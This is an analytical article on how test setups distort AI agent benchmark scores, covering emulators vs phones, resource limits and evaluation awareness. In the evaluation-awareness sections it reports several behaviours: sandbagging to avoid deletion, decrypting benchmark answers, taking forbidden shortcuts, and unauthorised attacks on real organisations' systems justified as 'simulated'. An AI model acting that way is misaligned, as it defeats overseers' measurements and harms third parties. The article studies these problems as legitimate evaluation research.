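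Xiaomi tests and trains its agent, Xiaomi-GUI-0, on a pool of hundreds of phones, dozens of tablets and hundreds of virtual devices. Cao and colleagues run apps on the virtual devices if they are stable there, and use the physical devices for apps that depend heavily on real hardware, networks or accounts.

This is a sensible way to use expensive phones, but it makes the pool's physical and virtual devices hard to compare. The phones run the apps that are hardest to virtualise, which may also have the most logins, security checks and adverts. If the agent did worse on the phones, the apps alone could explain the difference.

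In Cao and colleagues' main results, Xiaomi-GUI-0 completed 78.9% of tasks on AndroidWorld's virtual phone and 72.0% on RealMobile, Xiaomi's own benchmark on physical phones. Each score is an average of four runs. RealMobile has 100 tasks in 14 commercial apps, and 57 of the tasks involve more than one app. The phones have test accounts, and purchase tasks end at the final confirmation page.

Its scoring also differs from AndroidWorld's. Experts divided each task into steps, usually three to six, and a run succeeds only if the agent completes all of them. Certain mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, reduce the score to zero. On average Xiaomi-GUI-0 completed 85.8% of the steps in a task, which means many of its failures were partial.

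The difference of 6.9 points between the two benchmarks looks like a sim-to-real gap, but the tasks changed along with the phone. Let $S(e,T)$ be the agent's success rate in environment $e$ on task set $T$, with $R$ for RealMobile's tasks and $A$ for AndroidWorld's. Then

$$S(\text{phone},R)-S(\text{emulator},A)=\underbrace{S(\text{phone},R)-S(\text{emulator},R)}_{\text{effect of the environment}}+\underbrace{S(\text{emulator},R)-S(\text{emulator},A)}_{\text{effect of the tasks}}$$

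The left side is −6.9 points. Calculating either term on the right requires a score for RealMobile's tasks on an emulator, which Cao and colleagues do not report. The physical phones raised the score by 13.1 points if those tasks are 20 points harder than AndroidWorld's, but lowered it by 6.9 if the two sets of tasks are equally hard.

RealMobile's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Xiaomi-GUI-0 completed all ten tasks that tested basic operation, but only 43.8% of the 16 that tested whether it would refuse a risky request or recognise an impossible one, such as a request for a cycling route from Beijing to New York. This 56-point difference between two groups of tasks on the same physical phones is about eight times the difference between the two benchmarks.

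Cao and colleagues collected training data from AndroidWorld's 20 apps and from 100 popular commercial apps. The agent's familiarity with these apps could therefore have raised both scores by unknown amounts.

Other agents' scores differ much more between the same two benchmarks. UI-Venus-1.5-30B, an openly available model, scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld and 21.0% on RealMobile, while ByteDance's Seed 1.8 scored 70.7% and 65.0%. Cao and colleagues take the poor results of open models as a sign that training on emulators and public benchmarks transfers badly to real phones. The scores fit that explanation, but they could also arise because some models are worse at long tasks that span several apps. These results are a good reason not to assume that a high AndroidWorld score will carry over, and no standard discount would predict every agent's RealMobile score from its AndroidWorld score.

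### Developers that test their own agents

Scores reported under the benchmark name AndroidDaily have differed widely. The benchmark has 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, and an AI judge compares each run with written guidelines on what the agent must do, how good its output must be and what it must avoid. The judge agreed with human evaluators 87.37% of the time. In May 2026, Sui and colleagues reported that the strongest model they tested completed 62.0% of the tasks. Two months later, Zhou and colleagues reported 97.5% for Alibaba's agent and 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

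Better models probably explain part of this rise. But Alibaba ran the tasks on its own phones and accounts, and it says it evaluates its physical-phone tests with AutoJudge, which can exclude environment errors. The published scores do not separate these influences. A fair comparison would test the same model under both setups, or at least have both judges score the same recorded runs.

All of these companies have a stake in the results. Alibaba wrote MobileWorld-Real, built the judge and ran the tests, and its own agent came first. It kept the benchmark's tasks out of training, but the agent had trained on the same kind of phone pool, practice its competitors may not have had. StepFun introduced an earlier version of AndroidDaily, with 235 complete tasks, in the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), which presents the company's phone agent. Xiaomi makes phones and an agent to run on them,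 and its staff also worked on MobileBench-OL.

This does not make the scores wrong. Xiaomi's agent came third on Xiaomi's own benchmark, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0% and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro at 80.0%, and the best performer on MobileBench-OL was another ByteDance model. Developers are more likely to influence results through choices that each look reasonable, such as which apps to include, which tasks to drop and when to blame a failure on the phone. Outsiders can check the last of these most easily if the developer publishes each agent's number of environment errors along with the recorded runs.

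## Computing resources, time limits and test setup

AndroidWorld includes a task about pausing a stopwatch, and its success check requires two items labelled "Stopwatch" on the screen. The benchmark's standard emulator can satisfy this check, but another emulator came with a clock app that has only one such item. No agent could have passed the task there, and all 24 runs failed. Scores can therefore differ even between two emulators.

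The example comes from *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* by Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), which details how the company Minitap tested its phone agent on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks.

### Three environments with different tasks

Minitap ran 90 of the tasks on cloud emulators, which are virtual phones on remote servers. Another 16 ran on physical Pixel 7 phones, and 10 ran on the emulator AndroidWorld normally uses. The first version of the agent attempted each task twice, with different random values.

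| Tasks | Cloud emulators | Pixel 7 phones | Stock emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks that the cloud emulators support | 79.4% | not run | not run |
| 16 tasks that need a settable clock or Bluetooth | not run | 93.8% | not run |
| 10 tasks that need text messages, a camera or certain screen data | not run | not run | 100% |

The phones' lead of 14.4 points over the cloud emulators cannot be attributed to hardware, because no task ran in more than one environment. The tasks changed along with the environment, a problem known as confounding that also affects the two scores for Xiaomi's agent. The 16 phone tasks may be easier than the 90 cloud tasks.

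The agent passed 30 of its 32 runs on the phones, equivalent to passing 15 of the suite's 116 tasks. Another 100 tasks have no phone result, so the agent's success rate on phones over the whole suite could be anywhere from 13% to 99%. Repeating the same runs would make the table's three scores more precise, but filling its empty cells would require running the same tasks in both environments.

Minitap then improved the agent and tested it three times per task with new random values. The agent scored 99.2% on the cloud emulators, 93.8% on the phones and 94.9% on the stock emulator. Its score on the phones went from 14 points above its score on the cloud emulators to 5 points below, although the phones ran the same 16 tasks as before.

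Three of the seven failures in the final 348 runs happened on the phones, and all three were on questions about a sports-tracking app. One question was about "skate boarding", but the app also listed "skateboarding", so an agent that counted both could fail the success check. The question would also have been ambiguous on an emulator.

### Missing features, Android versions and administrator access

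Minitap split the tasks between cloud emulators and phones because the emulators had no telephony, Bluetooth or adjustable clock. It ran 11 tasks that depend on AndroidWorld's fixed date on the phones, along with five Bluetooth tasks. Minitap also changed 12 goals so that they always give a full date, where AndroidWorld sometimes says "tomorrow". The correct answers are the same, but the agent no longer has to work out which day the goal means.

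Favreau and colleagues included the impossible stopwatch task in the first agent's score. Removing it would raise the cloud result from 79.4% to 80.3%. For the final test, they moved it to the stock emulator, along with two tasks that needed apps missing from the cloud emulators. The stopwatch task explains less than one point of the cloud score's later 20-point rise.

The stock emulator ran Android 13, the cloud emulators Android 14 and the phones Android 17. Android 14 refuses to install apps built for very old versions, including one of AndroidWorld's apps, so Minitap had to override the block. Folder names were also case-sensitive on the cloud emulators but not on the stock emulator. Without a correction, the note-taking app and the test software could have used different folders, which would have looked like a failure by the agent.

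AndroidWorld relies on root access to prepare apps and read their databases. The cloud emulators and the phones did not allow it, so Minitap re-signed the apps with its own key and used a helper program to reach the apps' data. Without root access, the cloud emulators and phones were closer to a customer's phone than the stock emulator is.

According to Android Developers' *Create and manage virtual devices*, Google's emulator does not allow root access on versions that include the Play Store, while the open-source versions allow it but lack Google's apps and services. AndroidWorld's stock emulator is a compromise that has root access and Google's background services but no Play Store. The scoring method therefore helps determine what kind of phone the agent is tested on, because some methods need root access.

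An agent's own software can cause a task to be scored incorrectly. The program that Minitap's agent used to read the screen also emptied a list of screen elements that one task's success check relied on. The agent scored zero on that task whatever it did, until Minitap changed the test software and repeated every run of the task.

### Memory and processor limits

The clearest measurement of how computing resources affect a score comes from coding tests in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with six different allowances of memory and processor time. In this benchmark, agents work through a command line inside containers, and each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power.

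Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended computing resources but also treated them as a strict maximum, and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above the recommended amount.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
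|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory allowance prevented most crashes but barely changed the score, because most agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Raising the allowance further reduced errors by another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4, so more than half of the extra successes must have come from runs that would not have crashed. With more memory, the agent could use methods that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages.

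In one task, AI models have to build a statistical model. Some start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. If the memory limit is strict, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, so changing the limit could change which AI model ranks first.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need less memory. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Chance alone can produce differences of that size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on a version of SWE-bench varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points under the same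 setup.

Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks whose resource limits were too low for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. For version 4.0, its developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then choosing limits that did not affect the final scores.

### Overloaded servers

A virtual phone also shares its server with other programs. Minitap ran up to 27 cloud emulators at once. Under heavy load, parts of its stock emulator took 20 to 40 seconds to answer requests that AndroidWorld abandons after 10 seconds. Minitap extended the timeout because a slow server could otherwise have spoiled a run in which the agent made no mistake.

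Minitap also repeated 250 runs that had taken place on overloaded servers, following a rule it had set before seeing any new results. Fourteen failures became passes and seven passes became failures, a net gain of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +6.4).

The interval includes zero, so Minitap did not detect an effect of overload, but this does not show that there was none. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own intervals. Minitap's results are compatible with a gain of six points, as large as the whole effect in Anthropic's experiment.

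Some of the 21 changes probably had nothing to do with the servers. In the first agent's two ordinary rounds, 15% of tasks passed in one and failed in the other, although the random values also differed between those rounds. When Minitap compared 90 tasks at different times to see whether timing mattered, the scores differed by 5.6 points, and the interval for that difference also included zero. Detecting an effect of two or three points would take many more runs.

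### Time and step limits

When a test has a time limit, the score depends on the speed of the whole system as well as the agent's ability. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces lost time on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to slow responses from the AI model's servers and to parallel runs that share one internet connection and slow each other's downloads. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time.

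The software around a model can also use up time. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, switching the same OpenAI model to different agent software lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. More time for each task closed the gap, so the audit attributes the drop to the time limit rather than a lack of ability. Comparisons are unfair if only some agents get the extra time. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the developer of the agent OB-1 had to resubmit its scores that year with the correct limits, and that OB-1 still came first.

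Minitap's time limit hardly mattered, since only one of the first agent's 232 runs reached the 30 minutes allowed for each task. AndroidWorld also limits the number of steps, but Minitap's setup ran each whole task as a single AndroidWorld step, so that limit never applied. The first agent used more actions than AndroidWorld would have allowed in 35 of its 193 successful runs.

Counting those 35 runs as failures would lower the overall score from 83.2% to 68.1%, a drop slightly larger than the gap between the phones and the cloud emulators. This is probably an upper estimate, since an agent designed for a strict limit might have used fewer actions. The same adjustment would lower the final agent's average from 98.0% to 87.9%. Minitap's headline result of 100% is the share of tasks that the final agent passed at least once in three attempts.

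Testers also disagree about how to treat a run that reaches a limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs faster, counts running out of time or memory as the agent's failure, but replaces runs broken by faults in the infrastructure or the connection to the model. *TerminalWorld* (2026) also counts a timeout as a failure, unless the container took too long to start and no agent could enter. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the marking software grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of those runs pass, so a timeout doesn't always mean that the task was unfinished.

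### Token budgets

Many tests limit tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because developers charge for them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) in which cybersecurity agents' scores kept rising as their token budgets grew by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of points.

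The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as failures.

This pattern does not always hold in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

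| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

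The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual small budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

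McFadyen and colleagues did not have to repeat every test at every budget. They let each run continue up to a high limit and recorded when it first reached its final mark. If run $i$ ends with mark $s_i$ and first reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the average score of $N$ runs at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where the last factor is 1 if the run reached its mark within the budget and 0 otherwise. The result is a curve that shows the score at any smaller budget. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a limit on time or steps may have stopped the agent before it could use its remaining tokens.

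AISI found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the length of task, in human working time, that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a low budget can also make progress look slower than it is.

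### Limits that also exist in deployment

Some of these limits would also apply to a real user, so removing them would make a test less realistic. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a token limit stops an agent early, its score is not an accurate measure of general cybersecurity ability. If the benchmark is meant only to measure a particular agent with a particular budget, the score may be correct, but it may not apply to people who spend more.

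| Condition in the test | Counterpart in deployment |
|---|---|
| No Bluetooth, or a clock that nobody can set | None on an ordinary phone |
| A success check that expects a particular clock app | None |
| An overloaded server | None for an app on the user's own phone, though old phones can also be slow |
| No administrator access | The same on most phones as sold |
| A time limit | The user's patience, or a deadline |
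| A token budget | Whatever the user is willing to pay |

Test conditions with no counterpart in real use are artefacts. An evaluator can fix them, move the task to another environment as Minitap did, or report the task as untestable. Reading the logs of failed runs helps to find these artefacts. Conditions that do have a counterpart should stay, at a level that matches real use.

The right budget for a test depends on who would use the agent. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with a valuable target could easily pay that, so testing with a much lower budget would understate the risk. Someone who wants a meeting added to a calendar would not pay $10 for it, and might object even to the $1.32 per task that Minitap's first agent cost on the cloud emulators. For that person, a score at a small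 budget is more realistic.

A test can also give a model more help than it would get in deployment. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Reliable automatic tests can give a programmer's model something close to this feedback, but a person who asks a question because they do not know the answer cannot provide it, so the 8.3-point gain is the better guide for them.

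## When apps or models recognise a test environment

A virtual phone can have everything a task needs and still produce a different result from a physical phone, because an app or the agent may detect the test and behave differently. App developers check for emulators to prevent fraud, cheating and automated abuse. An agent under test is also automated, so these defences can block it even when it has done nothing wrong.

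### What apps check

Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app's server check whether the app is genuine and unmodified, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether the device is genuine and certified (Google, *Overview of the Play Integrity API*). The server then uses the result to determine what the user may do.

The device verdict has several levels of trust. The highest requires security signals from the phone's hardware and, on Android 13 or later, a recent security update. Since May 2025, the standard level on those versions has also required hardware-backed proof that the phone passed verified boot, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. An emulator normally lacks that hardware, which is consistent with the attestation failures in *Relocate and Emulate*.

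Some apps then will not run. BlackBerry warns developers who use its security software that their apps cannot run on an Android emulator while Play Integrity is on, because the check fails during set-up. Tasks in such an app cannot be tested on an emulator, just as bootloader tasks could not be in the Android security study.

A partial restriction is harder to notice than a complete block. Google advises developers to vary their responses, for example between full access, limited access, limited access after a CAPTCHA, and refusal. It also suggests protecting valuable or sensitive actions instead of blocking the whole app. A shopping app could therefore let an agent on an emulator search for products and fill a basket, but block the payment. Unless someone reads the log, that run looks like a failure by the agent.

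Since the decision happens on the company's server, it can change without an app update, and freezing the app's version, as AndroidWorld does, would not keep it fixed. Google also recommends that developers collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, so an app may behave normally for months after detecting an emulator, until the company changes its policy.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* gives emulator detection as one of the main reasons for the company's pool of physical phones. According to the report, emulator tests leave out many commercial apps and situations that arise with real accounts, such as payment authentication and manual identity checks.

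Tasks that involve money or identity are therefore the most likely to be left out of an emulator test, and mistakes in them harm the user most. A test that never reaches a payment screen cannot show whether the agent would return control to the user there, as Xiaomi wants.

Physical phones can also fail some checks. Play Integrity can report whether another app on the phone could capture the screen or control the device, and Google suggests that developers ask the user to disable such an app before opening sensitive features. A phone agent may work through this kind of app. If so, its customers would face the same obstacle, and the test should keep it. Play Integrity can also flag a device that has made unusually many requests in the past hour. This is more likely to affect a test phone running tasks all day than a customer's phone, so it could make a physical-phone score too low.

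### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models which were which.

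*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's results as an AUROC of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and 0.95 on agent transcripts. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen one from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript. The researchers picked the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ is "test" and 0 otherwise, the score for a transcript $\tau$ with $K$ questions is

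$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k .$$

AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

Part of this reflects differences in transcript type and writing style rather than clues in the test environment. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of those from real use, and the rest came from agents. A model that labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real would score about 0.60. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts.

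The wording of the question can also reverse the model's answer. On a small set of SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of real programming work.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a direct question prompts a model to look for clues it might otherwise ignore. The bound holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The transcripts come from chats and, mostly, coding agents, so they do not show how often an agent recognises a virtual phone. AndroidWorld does offer possible clues, such as a clock that always starts on the same day in October 2023.

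Researchers can also look for recognition inside a model without asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier trained on internal activations could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it.

A fall in how often models mention being tested is poor evidence that a test has become more convincing. The UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.6, and two accounts of its results report that spontaneous mentions fell from 11% to 2.3%. Both also report that recognition rose, but their figures differ, possibly because they describe different measures. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a rise from 12.5% to 45.5% when the models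 were asked afterwards, while *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, gives a rise from 72% to 80%.

### When recognition changes a score

Recognising a test can raise a model's capability score if it helps the model find the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models can track down obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This takes a different skill from the one the benchmark is meant to measure, so the score loses construct validity.

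A model can also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes one model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that a model can hide an ability when a high score would have bad consequences for it, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, say that models have underperformed on tests that appeared to be about safety, but they rely on someone else's post and did not test the claim themselves.

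Recognising a test can change how often a model cheats, so it may lower a score as well as raise it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which a task gave the model an opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. If the marking software had accepted the shortcut as a pass, recognising the test could have lowered Fable 5.2's score while making the score more accurate. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

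*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger comparison from OpenAI, suggests that how a model interprets a test's purpose matters more than whether it recognises the test. The study examined how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations from real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply behaved better when watched.

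Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating its correct purpose raised success substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. The line in peralice's experiment may have worked for the same reason, since it included what the test measured, which was behaviour.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes tests in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between mentions of testing and good behaviour, because the researchers changed the features themselves. But these features may have other functions, such as helping the model notice a scam, so awareness of testing may not account for the whole effect.

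A high rate of test awareness does not show how much that awareness changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how those choices changed. The 43% could include both trivial and serious changes, in either direction.

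Apart from the BrowseComp cases and the sandbagging example, this evidence is more about honesty and caution than ability. It gives evaluators good reason to check for an effect on capability scores, but it doesn't show how much to adjust a score up or down.

### Real systems inside a supposed simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the real internet.

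The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident with Claude Mythos 5, but its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

Only two of the four models in Anthropic's assessment argued that the internet they had reached was simulated.

| Model | How it interpreted the real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet |
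| An internal research model | Parts of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the output as real for only 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% when it saw each piece on its own and 31% during the period when it was deliberating about the question.

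These comparisons exaggerate the bias somewhat. The separate copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, and they had not seen the instructions saying that the environment was simulated. Those instructions were evidence too, and a reasonable model would have begun with a low probability that the systems were real. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence $E$ on that starting point:

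$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{real})}{P(E\mid\text{simulated})}.$$

If a model starts with a 1% probability that a system is real, then sees five independent clues that are each three times as likely on a real system as on a test system, the probability should rise to about 71%. Mythos 5 saw many more than five clues, though they were probably not independent.

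The model's answers to questions are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm. When the model admitted that they might, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, although the question contained no new evidence. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

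In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned tasks.

The company also replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Telling the model explicitly that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

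Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, and it changed its behaviour when told that it lacked permission. It acted against the target in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of replays with added evidence of a real business. With a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. With an explicit prohibition from the operator, the rate fell to zero. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed the problem.

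These percentages come from replays that began partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the answers, and it trusts the differences between conditions more than the individual rates.

To test newer models from the beginning of a task, Anthropic built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, but Mythos 5 had given the same reason while attacking real systems.

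## Running the same tasks in both environments

An evaluator can measure how much a virtual phone changes an agent's score with a paired comparison, which runs the same agent on the same tasks in both environments and compares the results task by task. This would provide the data missing from the comparison of Xiaomi's two scores. It would also provide the results missing from Minitap's test, which ran some AndroidWorld tasks only on emulators and the others only on physical phones.

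### How a paired comparison works

The evaluator keeps everything except the environment the same: the model, the software around it, the wording of each goal, the starting data, the time and step limits, and the scoring rules. The agent then attempts every task in both environments, and each task has one of four outcomes: the agent succeeds in both, only in the emulator, only on the physical hardware, or in neither.

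| | Passed on the phone | Failed on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed on the emulator** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Failed on the emulator** | $c$ | $d$ |

With $N$ tasks, the emulator score is $(a+b)/N$ and the phone score is $(a+c)/N$, so the phone score minus the emulator score is

$$\frac{c-b}{N}.$$

The tasks in cells $a$ and $d$ had the same result in both environments, so they cancel out. Only the tasks whose results differed provide evidence about whether the environment matters.

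McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain. If the environment makes no difference overall, a task that changed is as likely to have gone from pass to fail as from fail to pass, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is then

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

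The exact $p$-value is 1 when $b=c$. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a comparison of language models on Yiddish, uses the exact form of the test. When many tasks change, an approximation is good enough. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$, where a value above 3.84 corresponds to a $p$ below 0.05.

Suppose two agents each pass 70 of 100 tasks on an emulator and 60 on a phone.

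| | Passed both | Emulator only | Phone only | Failed both | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 56 | 14 | 4 | 26 | 0.03 |
| Agent B | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 |

Agent A's results changed on 18 tasks, and 14 of those changes favoured the emulator. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Agent B's results changed on 40 tasks, and its split of 25 to 15 is much more likely to arise by chance. Both agents scored 70% in the emulator and 60% on hardware, so a test that ignored the pairing would give $p=0.14$ for each.

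Pairing helps because easy tasks tend to be easy everywhere. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about two models answering the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for one agent in two environments. If the two sets of results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly

$$\frac{c-b}{N}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

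which gives a drop of 10 points, plus or minus 8, for Agent A, and plus or minus 12 for Agent B.

The interval deserves at least as much attention as the $p$-value. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a comparison of two models in German with a $p$ of 0.39, but the interval spanned 25 points either way, which is too wide to show that the models performed equally. Very small tests cannot reach the usual threshold. If only five tasks change outcome, $p$ is 0.06 even when all five change in the same direction.

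### Chance, related tasks and missing pairs

An agent's results also vary between runs in the same environment, as they did for 15% of tasks in Minitap's two ordinary rounds. A task that an agent passes half the time in both environments will give different results in half of all paired runs. This noise adds to $b$ and $c$ about equally, so it does not create a false gap on average, but it can hide a small real one. A different result on a single task is therefore not proof of an environment effect.

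Running each task several times in both environments reduces noise and gives the evaluator a pass rate for each task in each environment, instead of a single pass or fail. The evaluator can then use a paired *t*-test on the differences in pass rate between the environments.

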